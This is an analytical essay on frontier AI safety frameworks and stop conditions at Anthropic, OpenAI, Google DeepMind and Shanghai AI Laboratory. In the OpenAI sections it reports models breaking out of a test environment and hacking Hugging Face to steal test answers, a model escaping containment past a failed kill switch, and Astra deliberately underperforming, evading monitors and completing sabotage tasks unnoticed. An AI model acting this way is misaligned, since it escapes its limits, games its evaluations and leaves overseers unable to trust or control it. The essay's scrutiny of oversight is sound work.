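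The delay also lacks most of the parts of a stop condition. Anthropic did not announce beforehand what would cause it and has not published a level of security that would end it. The executives who decided to begin the delay will also decide when to end it. Version 3.1 had added a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Anthropic has now done so, but the policy did not require it to. Anthropic updated its policy page two days after the announcement, but the page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current text (Anthropic, 2026).

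In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry should slow down and that the law should require safeguards at certain thresholds. He also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This keeps the 2023 promise to stop but drops its levels, tests and deadline. The new promise may be sincere, and a company is safer if its leaders mean it. But a rule is supposed to hold even when the people in charge are under pressure, have been replaced, or have persuaded themselves that the danger is manageable. In November Anthropic's leaders wanted to wait, so the episode cannot show what they would do if they wanted to continue and the old clause required them to stop.

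If version 2.2 of its policy were still in force and ASL-4 had been defined, Anthropic would have to show in a written report that its security met that standard before training a model past the upper research threshold. Under the current policy, it can restart in January, beginning pretraining as soon as its executives are satisfied, and it does not have to publish what satisfied them until its next Risk Report.

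## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI still had a written rule for halting development, six months after Anthropic had deleted its own. That month, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of danger in its framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on what the rule required, which the company had rewritten in April 2025.

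### The limits of 2023 and their replacement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included self-copying and AI research. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, both before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

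These thresholds are written as bright lines, but a score taken after mitigation depends on the safeguards as much as on the model, and no test can settle it alone. Suppose a model can write working attacks on well-defended software, which rates it high. Engineers train it to refuse such requests. Testers then repeat the evaluations, try to get past the refusals and fail, so the model now scores medium. Their failure shows only that they found no way through in the time they had, and a more patient attacker might find one later. OpenAI also counted restricting a model to trusted customers as a possible mitigation. Testing the model cannot show how much that restriction helps, so somebody has to decide whether it justifies lowering the score by a whole level.

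The framework also let OpenAI continue to make a model more capable if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. The chief executive or a delegate made that decision. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document when it appeared, but warned that it depended on the company honouring its spirit and "not gaming the metrics". He also thought the Critical thresholds were too high.

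In a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) restated both limits as current policy. Two months later it replaced them in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels, High and Critical.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | A score of medium or below after mitigation | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, if the model is at High or above |
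| Condition for further development | A score of high or below after mitigation | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| How OpenAI judges safeguards | It repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | It assesses each safeguard separately in a report |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked |
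| Rivals' conduct | No provision | Can justify weaker safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the evaluations | Outsiders test the model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and a test is feasible |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | The same |

OpenAI had a point when it called its old method of repeating the capability tests "flawed", since a model that refuses a tester still has the ability the tester was looking for. Under the new method, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and set a level of effectiveness that each safeguard must reach. This is a better way to examine safeguards, but the old levels had written definitions. For example, a medium model could at most make skilled attackers faster, while a high one could attack hardened targets without human help. If OpenAI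 had released a model as "medium after mitigation", critics could have compared the model with the definition, but they cannot do the same with "sufficiently", which has no definition.

For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, this would let development resume once the company had written the standard down, even if it had not yet built the safeguards or controls. Other passages mostly rule this out by requiring sufficient safeguards while development continues. The framework did not include the Critical standard, and its appendix gave example safeguards and required security practices only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before it did.

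The company also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and raised the one for AI research. In 2023 a model counted as critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which would be almost impossible to demonstrate. The 2025 version replaces that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model can reach the threshold sooner. For AI research, a model met the 2023 threshold if it could find and confirm, on its own, a way to double the efficiency of computing. Under the 2025 text it must be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

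OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, so no level of persuasive ability now triggers the framework's limits. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" without first lowering its risk score. The 2025 framework covers only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and now addresses it through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

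The competitor clause was also new. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. To do so, it must conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policies had a similar exception at the time. The required announcement gives outsiders something to check, but OpenAI can get much the same result without one. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave to that risk. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its announcements about Astra.

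### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra, outsiders argued for the first time that the company had crossed the Critical line. OpenAI had disclosed that two other models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

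A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that three experts told Fortune the models appeared to have met the definition, or that OpenAI needed to explain why they had not. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading. He conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws the models used might not have included the most serious kind. The attack-planning test looks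 like a closer fit, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, though OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face was not a hardened target. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions about the rating. In August it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, at High.

If the experts were right, the halt should have begun in July. But OpenAI itself decided whether the condition for halting had been met, and it gave no public answer for two weeks after the experts spoke.

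Johnson's group had accused OpenAI of breaking the framework once before. In February the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Before a model with that rating is used on a large scale inside the company, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The wording favours the critics, because long-range autonomy appears in the framework's explanation of the risk but not as a condition in its list of required safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI meet the requirement by arguing that a model lacks autonomous ability, so in practice the dispute was about whether OpenAI had to make that argument formally.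 The models that hacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked alone for days, which would have ruled out that argument for them.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any policy that matches safeguards to measured ability has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model will also guard it too lightly.

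### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments. The company introduced stricter security for its most capable models and began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal activities involving Astra, but only those that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

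The framework has no rule like Anthropic's old one, which required the company to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. It requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical "or are forecasted to reach" it, but requires a halt only for models that have reached it. OpenAI therefore acted before the halt clause required it to, but took measures that fell short of a halt.

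On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff ran smaller experiments. Many other Astra activities were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved its safety research first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety concerns.

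The new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This small stop condition is well designed because it sets a deadline and makes a pause the default when staff are uncertain. The framework's rule for whole models instead leaves the company to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

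OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute a model uses to produce its output. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the estimate is not a share of all the compute used in training. Monitoring is still a substantial expense for a safeguard that produces nothing to sell.

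OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. Chief executive Sam Altman had told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

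On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, although it had not finished rating Astra itself. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have memorised these public flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. These flaws had become public more recently, and OpenAI dated the set June to August 2026. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol while producing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could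 not have memorised them.

Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. These results are mainly relevant to the flaw-finding test, and OpenAI's summary of why it rated Astra Critical closely follows that test's wording. OpenAI chose this rating although it could have used the published results to argue for a lower one, since a browser and an operating system are fewer than the "many" systems in the definition.

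In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, placed tighter limits on users it considered risky, and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. At first, only a small group of testers would have access for advanced cybersecurity work, and more defenders would get it later. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

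OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that it had told the model to behave this way in most of these tests, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it released Astra. Deliberate underperformance hardly matters for cybersecurity, where Astra scored at the top, but in other areas it could conceal a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI believes the model has not reached.

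### Whether the limit held

There is a good case that the threshold worked. Before the public could use Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, held back its largest run and accepted a continuing cost for monitoring. The safeguards also improved, by OpenAI's own measurements. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built tests with tempting off-limits targets, based on the Hugging Face break-in. Sol pursued the targets in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These tests may favor Astra, because OpenAI designed them after the break-in, while it was training Astra to respect such limits, but a drop from 56 percent to zero is hard to dismiss.

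It is less certain that the threshold caused the delay. In August OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. In September it described the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident. The threshold and the incident probably both contributed. OpenAI's models had just hacked another firm, so the company would have had strong reasons to improve security even without a framework.

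The other reading is that OpenAI had turned a limit into a condition to be managed. Its framework required a halt at Critical, but the company never stopped all development of Astra between 7 August and 3 September. By the time it formally rated the model Critical, it had restarted the large run and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore reported the finding that should have started the halt in the same document as the finding that made a halt unnecessary. That document also said that Critical safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from building new attacks and quickly contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI may well have had a more detailed internal standard earlier, since it was applying its strictest security controls to Astra by mid-August. But it did not first publish the promised update to the framework, which would have let outsiders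 see the standard before OpenAI judged itself against it.

The 2023 text included a similar scenario, in which OpenAI forecasts that a model will become critical for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until mitigations can lower the score to high, and independent auditors confirm the result if the company can find suitable ones. In the actual case, OpenAI learned of the danger from tests run over a few days on an existing model, so it had less time to prepare than the scenario assumed. It also confirmed the result itself.

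Under its 2023 limits, OpenAI would have had to rate Astra medium after mitigation, two levels below Critical, to release it to the public. That rating would have been hard to settle from the refusal figures. If refusals were the only safeguard and each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one past Astra, and would almost always get one past Sol. The true risk could be much lower, because OpenAI has other safeguards to catch such people and real attempts are not independent. Some people would rate the remaining risk medium and others would not. The 2023 limits might have delayed the release, or OpenAI might have counted restricted access as a mitigation and released Astra at about the same time.

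Releasing a Critical model with adequate safeguards is also consistent with the Seoul commitments. OpenAI argues that defenders need models like Astra to find flaws before attackers do, and withholding the model entirely would have denied them that help. This argument supports limited access more strongly than a general release, although OpenAI restricted the abilities that mattered most.

The word "sufficiently" is the hardest part to assess from outside. Under the 2025 framework, staff must set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the jailbreak requests, but not what percentage it needed to refuse. The announcement would have read the same whether OpenAI had set a threshold of 90 percent in advance and Astra had met it, or had set one of 95 percent and then decided that other safeguards made up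 the difference. Publishing the thresholds before the tests would reveal little to attackers and would make the claim much easier to check.

On balance, the Critical threshold worked well as a warning indicator. It prompted more tests, stronger safeguards and a partial pause, and OpenAI disclosed its concern within a day. But it worked poorly as a stop condition, because OpenAI itself decided both when the halt applied and when its safeguards made one unnecessary. The company released Astra 27 days after the first public warning.

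### The pauses and guidelines that followed

OpenAI's broadest pause came after the release and was prompted by an incident rather than a test score. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of its restricted training environment and escaped. The company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, which affected more of its work than the August pause had.

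OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company had changed. Frontier training no longer has live access to the internet, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes improve OpenAI's ability to stop. Any stop condition depends on that ability, because a promise to halt development is worth less if the company cannot reliably switch off a model.

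During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

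The decision on GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a finished product, and is evidence against the view that the company will always find its safeguards sufficient. It had little to do with the framework's thresholds, which measure what a model can do, because GPT-6.1 failed on how it behaved. The 2025 framework treats alignment as one of several ways to show that a capable model is safe, and sets no separate limit for it. OpenAI evidently had an internal standard that could block a release, but outsiders do not know what score GPT-6.1 needed or whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same score.

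On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of model misbehaviour. If OpenAI made this requirement binding, it would be a stop condition that puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a run without adequate documentation could not continue. It would also apply to every frontier run, so nobody would first have to agree that a model was Critical. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It also doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or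 nuclear power. The requirement's effect would depend heavily on who reads the documentation and whether that person can refuse permission to continue.

OpenAI wrote in September that it was working on a framework to formalize these practices. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one. OpenAI's *Safety* page did not list a new Preparedness Framework among its latest entries around 10 November, and the overview of 18 November describes practices without replacing the thresholds. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that the company wanted developers to adopt common limits, but that proposal does not amend OpenAI's own policy.

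The text of April 2025 therefore seems to remain in force. OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in May, when it published a separate document on its legal duties. The April text still says that OpenAI has no Critical models, which has been out of date since 1 September. It also contains a promise to halt if a model reaches Critical in biology or AI research. OpenAI can change that promise before it applies. The Safety Advisory Group would review the new wording, and the chief executive would decide whether to adopt it, though the board could overrule him.

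## Alerts set below the danger level: Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory

In August 2026, after it had built Astra, OpenAI learned from a few days of tests that the model might be Critical. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, has tried since 2024 to get earlier warnings. It sets a danger level for each kind of severe harm and an alert somewhat below it. A model reaching the alert suggests that one of its successors may be dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, use a similar pair of lines, yellow and red.

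### A buffer measured in computing power

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* first appeared on 17 May 2024. It calls its danger levels Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities it would need for each. The first version had seven CCLs. A model would reach one of them if it enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks of the kind that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

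Google uses "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching a CCL. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run them often enough "that we have notice before that threshold is reached". It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with training efficiency, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The tests had to be easy enough that Google was confident a model would pass them before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the CCL.

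Suppose danger begins at 36 units of effective compute, so the alert must go off by 6. A model tested at 5.9 might not set it off. If the next test comes after a sixfold increase, at 35.4, the alert goes off just short of the danger level. If the tests work, this schedule guarantees a warning, but in the worst case it leaves almost no time to act. If Google instead tested at every doubling, the next test would come at 11.8, when effective compute could still roughly triple before reaching the danger level.

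This kind of buffer also lasts less time as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in the earlier example of a normal year for Anthropic, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold a year, it lasts about five. Since 2025, Google has reserved the right to test more often or move its alerts when progress is too fast for the buffer.

### From a hold to a response plan

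In the first version, Google also said what it would do if a model reached the alert before the safeguards were ready. It "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Google could therefore respond to a warning by testing again. But either response had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google released no model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards against misuse. These requirements came close to a stop condition for both development and release.

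The second version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in February 2025, introduced the term "alert threshold". It changed the hold to something a response plan "may involve". METR (2025) describes conditions for halting deployment as commitments to stop if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards do, and a company that says it may stop has not made that commitment. Google also dropped the sixfold and three-month figures and wrote that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

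Version 3.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) of September, left the hold out of the passage on response plans altogether.

| Version | When Google tests | What follows an alert | Hold on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim | A response plan | Google "would" hold, or add other protocols, if safeguards are not ready |
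| 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly" | An assessment of how close the model is to the CCL, then a response plan | The plan "may" include one |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after a material gain in ability | The same | Not among the listed responses |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with an exception for low-risk releases | The same, but the plan may also change the alert threshold | Not among the listed responses |

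Google's release rules, by contrast, have become broader. Version 2.0 required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before the "general availability" of any model that had reached a CCL, which left out previews and other restricted releases. The current text covers all external releases.

### What the current version requires

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest that Google DeepMind lists, requires Google to assess a new frontier model against the CCLs before first releasing it outside the company. Google may skip this assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers would accept the risk even if the model had reached a CCL.

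When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google "will assess" how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses. This assessment informs a response plan. Both steps are required, but the plan's contents are not fixed. Safeguards are central to "most" plans. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may instead update the alert threshold.

Google has stronger duties once a model reaches the CCL itself. It must write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external release. For a model at one of the AI research thresholds, the same requirements apply to high-risk uses inside the company, such as having the model automate AI research. These are stop conditions, since nobody may go ahead without approval, but Google does not identify the body that gives it. The newsletter analysis *Google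 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement, but called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

No clause orders a halt to development. The closest is a security rule, under which a model at a CCL poses an acceptable risk for further development if its weights have the recommended protection, or protection that Google "otherwise" judges adequate, for example because it matches what other developers give to similar models. Continuing to develop a model with inadequate security would therefore seem to breach the framework, though Google doesn't specify what would happen next. Google states explicitly that further development doesn't require safeguards against misuse.

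Rivals' conduct can affect Google's risk assessment in the same way. In version 2.0, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since removed that sentence, but its staff may now count the weak safeguards on another company's public model as a reason to think that a Google release adds little risk. They may do so without announcing it, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause requires an announcement.

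In 2024 Google was also exploring whether to tell outside bodies when a model reached an alert threshold. Under version 3.1 it "aims" to inform governments once a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but an alert alone does not lead to any disclosure.

### Danger levels that moved

An alert is defined by its distance from a CCL, so changing the CCL also changes the alert. Google DeepMind (2025) said its rewrite that September sharpened the CCL definitions to pick out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The wording may be sharper, but the definitions no longer include numbers.

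For cyberattacks, a model reached the 2025 threshold if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with using 2024 AI. A model now reaches the threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". For AI research, the 2024 threshold was a model that could, for example, triple the pace of progress in algorithms. In February 2025 Google's example was overall AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. By April 2026 the text referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

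A smaller change in the research threshold may matter more. The 2025 wording covered a model that "can" accelerate AI development or already has. The 2026 wording covers only one that "has been used" to do so, so a model cannot cross the threshold until the acceleration has happened. Bank capital also has this weakness as a measure, since it changes only after the trouble has started. Google has a reason to look at results, because nobody is likely to put more effort into AI research with its models than Google itself, and its own pace is therefore good evidence of what they can do. But an alert for this threshold has to be a forecast, and the framework gives no method for making one.

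Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Version 2.0 defined a CCL in almost the same words, so Google has moved this danger from its higher category to its lower one, but with firmer duties. A model that reaches the threshold now needs periodic risk assessments, and approval before external release or high-risk internal use. The September 2025 version had treated the threshold as illustrative and attached no criteria for acceptable risk. Version 2.0 also had a second level, for models that could undermine control even while somebody monitored their output, and version 3.1 has no equivalent.

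Google became stricter on security, raising its recommendation for weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs from the second of RAND's five security levels to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic had narrowed its standard on insiders eleven months earlier.

### The Gemini alerts

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published documentation of its safety tests about three weeks later. According to Fortune, critics said the delay appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. One expert called the six-page document "meager". Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

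By June, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available, it had reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The main evidence was that the model solved about half of the hard challenges in a set of hacking tests Google uses to measure the separate skills an attacker needs. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, also lists this conclusion. In response to the alert, Google committed to testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

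The next alert was for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that spends longer reasoning. Google reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had enough knowledge of some stages of making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to reach the early warning level. The card is dated 1 August, the day subscribers to the company's most expensive plan got access.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment. The model again crossed the cyber alert threshold. It solved nearly all of the hard challenges, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved half, but it completed none of a newer, harder set from start to finish, and Google placed it below the CCL. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini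 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived copy with commentary, Google found in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had also crossed the cyber alert threshold but remained below the CCL, and it kept its safeguards in place.

Replacing a test that models have nearly mastered is good practice, because the test can no longer distinguish a strong attacker from a very strong one. But replacing it also lets the developer choose evidence that will make the next model look safe. Gemini 3 Pro would have seemed close to the danger level on the old challenges alone, but far from it on the new ones alone.

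Google released its next-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and cybersecurity defenders got access first, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Everyone else had access from 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026). Giving defenders early access is a sensible response to a cyber alert, though an alert may or may not have prompted it here.

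Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than the previous year's six-page report. Google assessed the model against its CCLs and the new TCLs, tested how well the safeguards withstood jailbreaks, and had independent testers examine the model for each kind of misuse. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Four weeks later, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for accelerating research. AI may be accelerating research more at Anthropic than at Google, but the two companies also define the threshold differently, and each assessed itself.

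### How much time the alerts bought

An alert is meant to go off while a model is still below the danger level, as a warning about its successors, so a developer can release that model without necessarily defeating the alert's purpose. The fair measure of the alert is the time from when it first goes off to the first model that reaches the CCL.

For cyberattacks, that interval is at least eight months. Google had reported the first alert by June 2025, and in February 2026 it still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the CCL. The original buffer allowed for three months of fine-tuning, so the alert gave more notice than Google had planned for. But Google also replaced the CCL's tenfold test with "sufficient uplift" during this period, and a model that met the old definition might not meet the new one. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the eight months came from a well-placed alert and how much from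 a CCL that had become harder to reach.

Developers may also fail to use the time they have. OpenAI had about seven months between its first High model for cybersecurity and its first Critical one, and was still setting up new monitoring when that period ended. Google may have used its time better. It promised faster work on safeguards after the first alert, and the Argon report covers those safeguards at length. But the framework requires Google only to write a response plan, not to publish it, so outsiders cannot compare what it planned in 2025 with what it had ready in 2026.

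The public got almost none of the warning time. Google reported the Deep Think alert on the day of release and the Gemini 3 Pro alert in the month of release. People were using the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro before they could read about any test. Hospitals, software companies and governments also have to prepare for models that make attacks easier, and an alert announced at launch gives them no time to do so before the launch. The one clear exception is the thirteen days that defenders had with Argon, which were available only to those Google admitted.

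### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers had signed voluntary safety commitments the previous December, which included a promise to define baselines for risk but did not set any. The new framework has two lines. The red line is a threshold of intolerable risk, and the yellow line is an early warning below it. They divide models into three zones:

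- Green models can go into routine use with continued monitoring.
- Yellow models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- Red models require a suspension of development, deployment or both.

Analysts place the lines by considering where people will use a model, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would enable the harm. The yellow zone has more definite consequences than a Google alert, which can lead to any response plan Google thinks suitable. The red zone's consequences include the kind of development halt that Google removed from its response plans.

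The laboratory applied the scheme to recent models from several developers in a test report, also published in July 2025. No model crossed a red line.

| Area | Zone |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green for all models |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
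| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |

The last row resembles the "cannot rule out" finding that Anthropic had acted on two months earlier. The laboratory wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling before it could say more. Its updated report, published in February 2026, covered five areas in greater depth, but weapons were not among them.

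An outside tester has an advantage over a company that evaluates its own product because it has no launch date to meet, although Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models and so isn't fully independent. But an outside tester cannot make another developer act on the results. Most of the models in the yellow zone for persuasion were already in public use when the report came out, so a call for controlled release could have little effect.

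Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber results also differ from Google's. The laboratory found that every model it tested was below the yellow line, within weeks of Google announcing that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its cyber alert threshold. The two organisations may have set their warning lines at different levels, or tested different models with different tools. Either way, a warning from one organisation cannot be treated as equivalent to a warning from another.

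### Precursory capabilities

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes a common set of early signals. He repeats the familiar complaint that thresholds are loosely worded, and adds that existing frameworks cover too few risks and that outsiders cannot verify them. He would replace the companies' separate capability thresholds with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would agree on the list, but the Frontier Model Forum could start with a provisional one among its members. Companies would also commit to writing safety cases at set milestones and revising their policies in light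 of them.

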